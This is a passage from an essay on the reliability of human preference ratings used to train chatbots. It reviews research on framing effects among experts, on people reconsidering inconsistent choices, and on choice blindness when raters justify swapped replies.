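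Of the philosophers, 62 per cent said they already knew about framing effects and 13 per cent considered themselves experts on them, but neither group was more resistant to the effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of other philosophers. If anything, this suggests that ethicists are more sensitive to order, but the comparison included only 99 ethicists, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The subgroups were also small enough that the study could have missed a modest expert advantage.

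The experts may have been responding to a real difference in meaning. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two descriptions would then not be equivalent, and choosing differently could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have affected both problems equally, whereas answers to the second moved towards those that people had given under the opposite description. This is not decisive, because participants may have noticed that the problems were similar and repeated their first answer to stay consistent. Anyone who did this would look immune to framing, even though the first description had determined both answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's stronger point is that people who know the literature on framing presumably know that the numbers are meant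 to be exact, yet they responded to the wording as much as everyone else.

Experts in other professions have not done much better. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, among others, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The physicians were more inclined to choose surgery when they read the outcomes as chances of survival than when they read the same outcomes as chances of death. They knew from their training what the treatments involve, but that knowledge could not determine how to weigh the risk of dying in surgery against the chance of a longer life. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students, and a review of many framing experiments that found no significant difference between groups of participants.

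A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that philosophers rarely consider several short cases in quick succession, without any context or guiding question. This is a good reason to be cautious about what the experiments imply for philosophy. But raters and auditors often do work this way, which makes the experiments more relevant to annotation.

### Evidence for an expert advantage

The most favourable evidence for experts comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post by Horvath and Wiegmann. In a large online experiment, they tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five framing effects, each built into a moral scenario. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers but towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others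 read that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

Wording influenced both groups. The overall effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the shark case, only laypeople showed a significant effect. This is weak evidence of an expert advantage, since one group can pass a significance threshold that another narrowly misses. One of the researchers told a reader that the difference between the groups in the shark case would not remain significant after a correction for testing five effects. The difference in a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's would, so the philosophers do seem to have had some advantage there. Even so, that problem produced the largest framing effect of the five, and the effect was significant among the philosophers too.

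This conflicts with the 2015 experiment, in which philosophers did no better on the same kind of problem. The comparison groups may explain part of the conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other people who had graduate degrees, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople, so the philosophers' advantage could come from general education. Horvath and Wiegmann think their results offer "cold comfort" to the expertise defence, because nobody can predict without running experiments where philosophers will do better. A developer would have to establish an expert's advantage separately for each kind of frame.

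Horvath and Wiegmann also cast doubt on an earlier result. Tobia and colleagues had asked 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. The person was "you" in some versions and "Jim" in others. Among the undergraduates, 19 per cent said that they would be obliged to shoot and 53 per cent said that Jim would be. Among the philosophers the difference was reversed, with 36 per cent for themselves and 9 per cent for Jim. A second experiment with 49 philosophers and a trolley case also reversed the pattern that earlier researchers had found in undergraduates. But the samples were small, and Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in either group and suspect that there is none. If the reversal were real, it would be a problem for an audit, because experts would often overrule the crowd and so appear independent while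 responding to the same irrelevant detail.

Having a relevant skill may not protect experts from bias either. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that people usually draw from a word but the context rules out. Yet the philosophers were no less prone to the bias this skill seems most likely to prevent, and their judgments were not appreciably more accurate.

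### Feedback and checkable answers

Experts clearly outperform novices in some fields. Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people can develop trustworthy intuitions when a field has regular patterns and gives them prompt, clear feedback to learn them from. Chess players who overlook a threat, for example, may lose a piece on the next move. Horvath and Wiegmann mention chess and mathematics as fields where one would expect stark differences between experts and laypeople, but they did not find such differences in ethics.

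Some annotators, like chess players, can find out when they were wrong. A programmer who approves faulty code can run it and see it fail. A fact-checker who approves the wrong train times can look them up or hear from a passenger. People who get such corrections often enough may learn which cues mislead them, including confident wording and tidy layout. The developer can also use these outcomes to measure how often the expert is wrong.

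Questions of value provide nothing similar. Suppose an ethicist has to decide whether a chatbot's answer about assisted dying is fair to both sides. If he misjudges it, the mistake may never be exposed. Colleagues may disagree, but their objections are the same kind of judgment as his. Tobia and colleagues observe that there is no generally accepted way to assess whether a moral claim is true, and that most of the methods philosophers find attractive appeal to moral intuitions.

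Many approvals combine the two kinds of question. Choosing between the travel replies requires knowing which train times are right and deciding how much two errors matter in an otherwise useful answer. A railway expert can settle which times are right but has no special authority on how much the errors matter. A developer could ask the two questions separately, so that the expert judges only the factual one.

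Asking raters to score each quality separately does not guarantee that they judge each one independently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make a response's facts wrong, and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but raters still marked these responses as less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their ratings of specific qualities.

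### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also examined whether tone affects the errors that raters notice. The models they used are long obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment is still useful as an early comparison of crowd labels with more careful labels when presentation is deliberately varied.

Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to respond in a particular style. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain responses and another for authoritative, persuasive ones. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked each response for factual and other errors, and could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Since a change of style might also change how many errors a response actually contains, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table gives the share of responses that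 each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. If the researchers' labels are right, the crowdworkers also ranked the styles in the wrong order. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious responses contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The experiment therefore changed some of the substance as well as the tone, and nobody could have distinguished the two changes without the researchers' labels.

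Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They had designed the experiment to test whether confident writing conceals errors and could presumably recognise such writing, so they may have searched confident responses harder. Their sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 authoritative responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. Chance could explain that difference, but not plausibly the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

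This kind of adjudication is easier to defend on questions of fact, because a sceptic can look up the disputed claims. If Hosking and colleagues had instead decided which responses were tactful, a gap of the same size would have shown only that they and the crowdworkers disagreed.

Even a checklist can act as a frame. In the study, one group of crowdworkers checked for a list of specific errors before scoring overall quality, while another group gave a score without seeing the list. The first group's scores followed the listed errors more closely. That may be an improvement if the list contains the right things, but whoever writes it has already influenced the auditor's judgment.

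Hosking and colleagues also mention an analysis by other researchers of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred these answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Code is easy to test, but this protects an audit only if the auditor tests it.

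### Finding the right experts

Even if some people are less sensitive to framing, a developer still has to find them, and the obvious ways to do so all depend on somebody's judgment. Academic credentials are easy to verify, but the experiments above give little reason to think that credentials identify them, at least for moral questions.

Asking people whether their own views are stable works no better. In the 2015 experiment, 40 per cent of philosophers said that they had already held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect, but order influenced them as much as it did the others. Rini objects that it is embarrassing to call one's own professional opinions unstable, so the answers may not distinguish people with stable views from people who wish they had them. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their work and believe those intuitions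 to be reliable. This might rescue the expertise defence, but it would not help a developer much, because raters who want to keep their jobs have an even stronger reason to call themselves consistent.

A developer could also choose adjudicators by reputation. Schwitzgebel guesses that the order of presentation would not change the views of Frances Kamm and John Martin Fischer, who have published extensively on cases like these, though he admits nobody has confirmed this. But a philosopher's reputation depends largely on the approval of other philosophers. Eminent philosophers with stable views can also disagree. If one always condemns Push and another always permits it, the developer still needs someone to adjudicate between them.

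Such people may reach different verdicts for reasons unrelated to competence. Tobia and colleagues cite a finding by Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) that extraversion predicts some of philosophers' intuitions, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe as judgments about free will. This is not a framing effect, since the question stays the same. But if temperament influences experts' verdicts, a developer who appoints the adjudicator also influences the result, perhaps without knowing it.

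A more promising approach is to test people for framing effects and appoint those who show none. Schwitzgebel concedes that his data are compatible with most respondents being resistant to order effects, but he worries that someone who resists one influence may respond to others, such as mood or the opinions of the person asking. Unless the same few people resist everything, most will be susceptible to something. He also worries that even a 20 per cent chance that a judgment is unstable becomes serious when an argument depends on several such judgments. The test also requires someone to decide which wordings are equivalent, as with the app prompts in PluriHarms. If they wrongly treat two wordings as equivalent, the test would exclude the raters who noticed a real difference.

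### Screening raters with reasoning tests

Reasoning tests avoid this difficulty because their answers are not in dispute. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of simple math problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A developer can therefore select auditors who score well without trusting anyone's opinion of a chatbot's replies, and to that extent the selection is not circular.

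The developer needs to know whether a high score predicts resistance to framing, and the evidence about philosophers is not encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and another study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Yet the philosophers they tested themselves showed framing effects as large as other participants did. They also cite a study in which a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known logic puzzle, which suggests that skill at one reasoning task may not carry over even to a similar one.

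Comparisons between groups can't show whether the philosophers who score highest on the reasoning test are less sensitive to framing than other philosophers, and the 2015 experiment did not measure this. To justify using the test as a screen, a developer would have to give the same people both the test and rating tasks in different wordings, and see whether high scorers change their answers less often. The developer would again have to decide which wordings are equivalent, but could begin with factual items, where this is easier to decide.

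Attention checks are cheaper, and Hosking and colleagues used them along with other screens. Their crowdworkers were native English speakers whose previous clients had approved all their work. When one response in a pair answered the wrong prompt, the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97 per cent of the time. They were evidently paying attention, but they still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found in confident responses. Approval records also have a weakness, because clients who are easily impressed by confident answers will approve the work of raters who share their taste.

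Screening also changes whose preferences the dataset contains. Excluding people who reason badly about code makes sense when the raters are checking code, but it is hard to see why people who can solve the bat-and-ball problem deserve more say in how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user.

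## Experiments in which people reconsider their own judgments

In reflective re-rating, the original rater resolves her own conflicting judgments, so the audit doesn't need someone who knows better than she does. If she picked the lively travel reply as the better one and later as the worse one, the auditor shows her both questions and both of her answers and asks which answer should stand. She can see both wordings, whereas the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment had to imagine the other wording during a 15-second wait.

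The auditor still has to decide whether the two answers conflict, and the rater might disagree. Some experiments therefore ask the participants themselves whether their answers ought to match.

### What lotteries have in common with ratings

The closest tests come from research on choice under risk, in which economists ask people to choose between lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. Theories of rational choice include rules, called axioms, that these choices are supposed to obey, but people regularly break them. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether someone who breaks a rule has made a mistake or disagrees with the rule. One way to find out is to show people the choices that broke a rule and ask whether they consider them a mistake.

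Two of the rules matter directly for training on approvals. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when only A and B are available. If a rater breaks either rule, a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce all of the rater's choices.

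Other features of these experiments apply less well to chatbot ratings. Arithmetic can show that two descriptions of a lottery offer the same prizes with the same chances, but it can't show that two prompts about reverse-engineering an app make the same request. People choose lotteries for themselves, while raters judge replies meant for other users. Comparing two long replies again also takes more work than rereading a lottery, which takes seconds. The experiments can therefore show how reconsideration succeeds or fails, but their percentages probably won't hold for chatbot ratings.

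### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where they had broken those rules. One randomly drawn decision counted for payment, so participants had a reason to take each one seriously.

In the first stage, participants saw diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let a rule make certain choices for them or make those choices themselves. There were six real rules, six control rules that reversed them ("if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A") and six meaningless ones.

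In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to provoke violations of the rules. Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke a rule 30 per cent of the time if they had endorsed it and 24 per cent of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it, with a short explanation. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did. The rows do not always add up to 100 per cent, because a few people did both or made changes that left the conflict in place.

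| Rule | Endorsed it | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (same question, same answer) | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (ignore a prize both lotteries share) | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence (ignore an equal mixture with a third lottery) | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
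| Dominance (take the lottery with better chances throughout) | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six real rules | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | about 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistaken choices. They assume that the later answer better reflects what a person wants, because the person now knows more about the rule and its consequences. That is reasonable, but someone who knows more can still be influenced by how the screen presents the conflict.

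The control rules help detect people who go along with whatever an experimenter shows them. Only 5 to 15 per cent of participants endorsed each one, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix shows that about a third endorsed at least one of the six. When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule, they changed the choice rather than the rule 79 per cent of the time for real rules and 36 per cent of the time for control rules. The gap suggests that people were responding to the content of the rules. Still, it is hard to see why careful reflection would lead anyone to revise a sensible choice to fit a perverse rule.

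The instructions may also have encouraged participants to endorse the rules. They said that there were no right or wrong answers, but described one example rule, which was not among those tested, by saying "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule."

Dominance provides a check on reconsideration itself, because the question has a right answer for anyone who prefers more money to less. In one question, lottery A offered a 10 per cent chance of $2, a 5 per cent chance of $16 and an 85 per cent chance of $19. Lottery B offered a 5 per cent chance of $2, a 5 per cent chance of $3 and a 90 per cent chance of $19. Someone who compares the two line by line will notice $16 against $3 and may prefer A. Dividing the same chances into smaller pieces makes the answer obvious:

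| Chance | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $2 |
| 5% | $2 | $3 |
| 5% | $16 | $19 |
| 85% | $19 | $19 |

B pays at least as much as A in every row. Of the 55 people who had endorsed the dominance rule and then chosen A, only 18 switched to B when they saw the conflict. Another 25 left the conflict unresolved, and 12 gave up the rule. Across four questions of this kind, people corrected 29 per cent of their violations. An auditor who relied on such corrections to find the errors would have a sensitivity of 0.29, even though arithmetic gives the right answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck's example of a reconsideration screen repeats the lotteries in their original layout, so participants may have reread the version that misled them.

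Some participants may also have grown tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 per cent at the last. In a second version of the experiment, in which they saw more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

### Evidence from online participants

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence rule on 500 people recruited online. For example, suppose someone chooses between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. The chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under this rule the person should prefer the same prize both times.

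Online participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. If reflection led people to a principle they accepted on its merits, they should have changed their choices to fit the rule more often.

These participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop it (36 per cent against 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, and those who dropped the rule after 41 seconds. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had stronger preferences, or may have used the rule to settle choices they found hard. Another possibility is that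 deferring to a rule takes less time than thinking about whether to keep it.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment. Their analysis examined each rule separately and accounted for the correlation between answers from the same person. People clearly revised more towards the real rule than towards its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, the evidence was too weak to show whether people regard violations as mistakes or as justified. For example, the comparison for the consistency rule included only seven conflicts with its opposite.

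The new experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 people online. On average, they resolved 21 per cent of their violations by changing a choice to fit the rule, and 7 per cent by changing a choice to fit its opposite. This confirms the main finding for that rule, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. More worryingly, 78 per cent of participants endorsed the rule and 51 per cent endorsed its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have endorsed both. An auditor who planned to hold raters to principles they had already accepted would learn little from such endorsements.

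The two rules with the clearest results are the ones that a reward model's scores assume, which is mildly encouraging. But even for these rules, online participants changed their choices to fit the rule in only about one case in five.

### One retirement choice in two versions

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tested framing more directly in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. One screen presented a safer and a riskier investment as two-step lotteries, in which a 50 per cent chance might lead to another 50 per cent chance. A second screen presented the same investments as one-step lotteries, with the chances multiplied together. Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, 26.1 per cent initially chose differently on the two screens.

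The experimenters then put both choices on one screen. Participants said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently, and could change one choice, both or neither. They did the same for several other pairs of frames, and again in the second session two to four weeks later.

Participants chose inconsistently across frames in 22.4 per cent of possible cases at the start and 8.4 per cent at the end. Intransitive choices, in which a participant preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 per cent of possible cases to 5.3 per cent.

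The exception was a rule that Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", which says roughly that what might have happened instead should not affect a choice. These inconsistencies showed no sign of falling across the two sessions. Participants may have thought that the background mattered, or it may have kept swaying them even when they saw both versions together. Their revisions don't show which explanation is right, so an auditor who classified the background as a mere frame would be assuming the second.

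About half the time, the experimenters offered participants a chance to change choices that were already consistent. Participants changed these choices only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for inconsistent choices. This is good evidence that people don't change their answers just because they are offered the chance. It is weaker evidence against pressure to look consistent, because a person who felt that pressure would also leave consistent answers alone. Benjamin and colleagues say the main limitation of this kind of study is the risk that participants may do what they think the experimenter wants.

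They also estimated how much random error remained in the choices, assuming that people's underlying preferences follow the standard theory. The variance of the errors fell by 70 per cent, but the average willingness to take risks showed no systematic change. The estimates of the average are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, reconsideration made each person's answers more orderly without making the group more or less willing to take risks. An auditor looking for a bias that most raters share would want to know whether the average changed.

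### Violations that people stand by

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes break a rule for reasons they still accept after thinking about it. The 2026 revision also criticises Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens, because the absurd control rules may have made the real ones look better by comparison, and because the screens told participants that their choices were inconsistent with a rule but gave them no reason to think that breaking it might be sensible.

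One such reason is regret. In the following choice from their experiment, a random draw picks one column, and each lottery pays the amount in that column.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but lottery 1 has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9, compared with 38 per cent for lottery 2. Lottery 1 is therefore better according to the dominance rule. But if the last column comes up, a person who chose lottery 1 will get nothing and know that lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might knowingly choose lottery 2.

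Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn, without control rules. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and showed participants all their choices related to it, including those that followed it. They classified a violation as a mistake if the participant changed the choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the participant continued to break the rule and ended up not endorsing it. About a quarter of all cases fell into one of these categories, and 70 per cent of those were intentional.

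The result depends heavily on whom the analysis includes. Nielsen and Rehbeck considered only people who had endorsed a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. I expect an audit of approvals to face the same choice, since the auditor also has to decide whether to include raters who never accepted that two questions should have the same answer.

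The classification also counts a participant as an intentional violator if he rejected a rule, broke it and then changed nothing, even if he was just too bored to make the effort of correcting a mistake. Herweg and colleagues consider the possibility of fatigue and point out that people changed their opinion of the rule in 29 per cent of intentional violations, compared with 3 per cent of mistakes. But participants kept their original opinion in the other 70 per cent or so of intentional violations, and some of them may not have reconsidered anything.

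A conference abstract, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, also reports weaker support for the rules than Nielsen and Rehbeck found, and fewer revisions towards them. The experimental design closely matches that of Herweg and colleagues, so the abstract is probably an early account of the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### When a considered choice depends on the display

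Herweg and colleagues also showed their lotteries to another 112 people in a plainer format, which listed each lottery's prizes and chances but not which prizes would come up together. None of them broke the dominance rule, which 52 per cent of participants had broken at least once in the original formats.

This is a problem for reflective re-rating. Some participants who saw the original formats broke the dominance rule, reviewed their choices and stood by them. They would probably have followed the rule if they had seen the plain format. If the two formats present the same substance, then framing drove their considered choices, and reconsidering those choices in the original format did not reveal this.

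The formats may differ in substance, though. A person who cares about regret needs to know what the other lottery would have paid, and the plain format leaves this out. On that view, the participants who chose lottery 2 had a good reason that people shown the plain format could not see. The participants' second thoughts cannot settle which view is right, because each person saw only one format, so someone still has to decide.

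### Arguments for the answer a person rejected

The disagreement about regret continues an older one about the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome you would get whichever option you chose should not affect your choice. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument for whichever position they had not taken, then let them choose again. Violations of the principle persisted, but the study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

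Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this result in experiments with real payments. In the first experiment, 147 people chose between safer and riskier lotteries in two problems. Of the 60 who broke the sure-thing principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading an argument for doing so. Of the 87 who obeyed it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading an argument for breaking it. The share of people who broke the principle stayed at about 41 per cent.

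Reflecting on the arguments did make the violations systematic. At first, people broke the principle in both possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators followed the pattern defended in the argument for breaking the principle.

The argument for obeying the principle persuaded a larger share of its readers than the argument against it, so these participants were not simply doing as they were told. In a separate experiment, Kruse also found that people were about as likely to switch after reading both arguments as after reading only one. Even so, an auditor would probably find that many approvals were mistakes after showing every rater the argument for consistency, and might find that many consistent approvals were mistakes after showing every rater the argument against it.

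### How circularity can return

The screen on which people reconsider their answers is itself a frame. Its designer decides which answer comes first, whether to call the answers conflicting, whether to explain the conflict, and whether doing nothing preserves the original answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck, Herweg and colleagues, and Humphrey and Kruse made these decisions differently and reached different conclusions about how often people regret breaking a rule. They also used different lotteries and counting methods, so it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the screens. Even so, the regress returns unless someone can show that the final answer would have been the same on another reasonable screen.

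A rater can also become consistent without becoming right, because she can remove a conflict between two answers by changing either one. If she had called the lively travel reply both better and worse than the accurate one, she could settle on either reply and her record would be equally consistent. Similarly, a person who answered one question in two ways in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could satisfy the consistency rule by repeating either answer. Participants resolved most of those conflicts, but that alone does not show which lottery suited them better. Philosophers who recommend reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together, face a similar worry.

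People who revise conflicting answers may only be trying to look consistent. They generally don't like an authority to catch them in a contradiction, and a paid rater may worry that contradictions will lose him work. He can remove the embarrassment by making one answer match the other, without thinking about either. His explanation may not show whether he reconsidered, because people sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made when an experimenter has secretly substituted it for their real one.

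Asking raters to reconsider their conflicting answers won't reveal a stable bias, because a stable bias produces no conflict. A rater might like confident prose so much that she favours the more confident reply whether she is asked which is better or which is worse. Her answers agree, so the auditor has no conflict to show her. Showing her the answers anyway would probably achieve little, since Benjamin and colleagues' participants changed only 1.9 per cent of their consistent choices. That low figure suggests that people rarely look for problems in answers that already agree, although most of those choices may have needed no correction.

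### Separating reflection from compliance

A developer could test the screen's influence by randomising it. Suppose 200 raters have given conflicting answers about the travel replies. Half see a screen with the "better" question first, and half see one with the "worse" question first. If 70 per cent of raters settle on the lively reply when "better" comes first, but only 45 per cent do when "worse" comes first, then the order determined the final answer for roughly a quarter of the raters. The developer could also vary whether the screen explains the conflict, or whether raters must actively confirm an answer they want to keep. Similar results on every screen would suggest that the screen has little influence, although opposite effects on different raters could cancel out.

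Randomising the screen does not reveal pressure to look consistent, since every version may apply it equally. To detect that pressure, the developer could include false conflicts, which are pairs of questions that can reasonably have different answers. For example, a rater might say that the lively travel reply is more enjoyable and the dull one more useful. If the screen presents this as a possible inconsistency and many raters make the answers match, they are probably complying with the pressure. This would serve the same purpose as Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules, with material closer to the actual task.

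Two comparison groups would help identify changes unrelated to the conflict. One group would rate the same items again without seeing their earlier answers, because people often change their ratings over a few days. The other would look at pairs of consistent answers, as in the retirement experiment. Several weeks later, the developer could ask everyone the original questions again, one wording at a time. A rater who had made up her mind should give the same answer under either wording. One who had changed her answers only to make them consistent might return to her old ones, though she could also repeat the revised answers if she remembered them.

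Nielsen and Rehbeck could not identify people who were indifferent between two lotteries, and someone who is indifferent has no mistake to correct. Raters should also be able to say that the replies are equally good, that the questions differ, or that they don't want to reconsider. These answers should be treated differently. A tie is useful training data, a rater who says the questions differ is disputing the auditor's judgment that they are equivalent, and a refusal gives no information about the replies.

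Each rater should probably see only a few conflicts. Laboratory participants left more conflicts unresolved as they went on, even though their tasks were much shorter than rereading two chatbot replies.

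## Experiments that ask raters and model judges to account for a choice

Showing raters their conflicting answers requires at least two judgments from each person. Asking a rater once why she approved a reply takes less work, and asking a language model whether her approval was sound takes even less. If she says she picked the lively travel reply because it had more suggestions, an auditor can safely conclude that the wording of the question played no part only if people know what influenced them and are willing to say so.

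### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

Psychologists have asked people to explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

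Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when counting what they said in interviews afterwards. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as those for faces they had chosen. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen, as when one praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph on the table. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

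### Reasons for choosing the wrong reply

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and participants were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. That reply had no identifying letter, and the other reply was no longer on the screen.

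Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected by this measure. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original reply | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Fits the swapped reply | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped reply contained |
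| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The most worrying justifications are those that fit the swapped reply. One participant chose a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then swapped in a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Generic justifications would suit almost any reply, so an auditor learns nothing from them.

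Of the 111 undetected justifications that were specific enough to trace, 69 (62 per cent) fitted the original reply, so people's explanations were often connected to their real choices, even on a page designed to mislead them. Wu interprets these 69 justifications as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that participants had just read both replies and wrote their reasons without rereading the page, in which case they were explaining the choice they had really made.

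Wu used language models to classify the justifications and then checked the results by hand. Models can probably recognise an explicit objection reliably, but deciding which reply a vague sentence describes is harder. In a second round of review, models moved 13 justifications to a different category.

### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped photographs on a computer screen for 64 people, then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, participants identified only 20 of 68. Their pupils widened at both reported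 and unmentioned swaps, which suggests surprise. Many who kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

Something similar probably happened in Wu's experiment, since nine participants who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire. Grassi and colleagues also counted an explanation as a detection if it clearly referred to the original choice. If all 69 justifications that fit the original reply met this standard, the undetected share in Wu's experiment would fall from 91 to 56.5 per cent.

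Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people notice, because a platform that records only choices would receive the same corrupted signal either way. But the swap came after the choice, which an ordinary platform would have recorded correctly, so the 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Whether people notice also matters a great deal for an audit, because a rater who knows something is wrong might report it if the page had a button for doing so.

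Choice blindness is also not a framing effect, because Wu's trick changed only what raters saw after they had chosen. The sample is small too, and the reported margin of error (86 to 94 per cent undetected) is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat the 200 swaps as independent even though eleven people made all 18 objections. The participants were online crowdworkers, and professional annotators might behave differently. The crowdworkers agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close to ties. People may not care much which of two similar replies they have to defend, and Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported fewer swaps when they were less confident in their choice.

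### Wrong labels that barely affect accuracy

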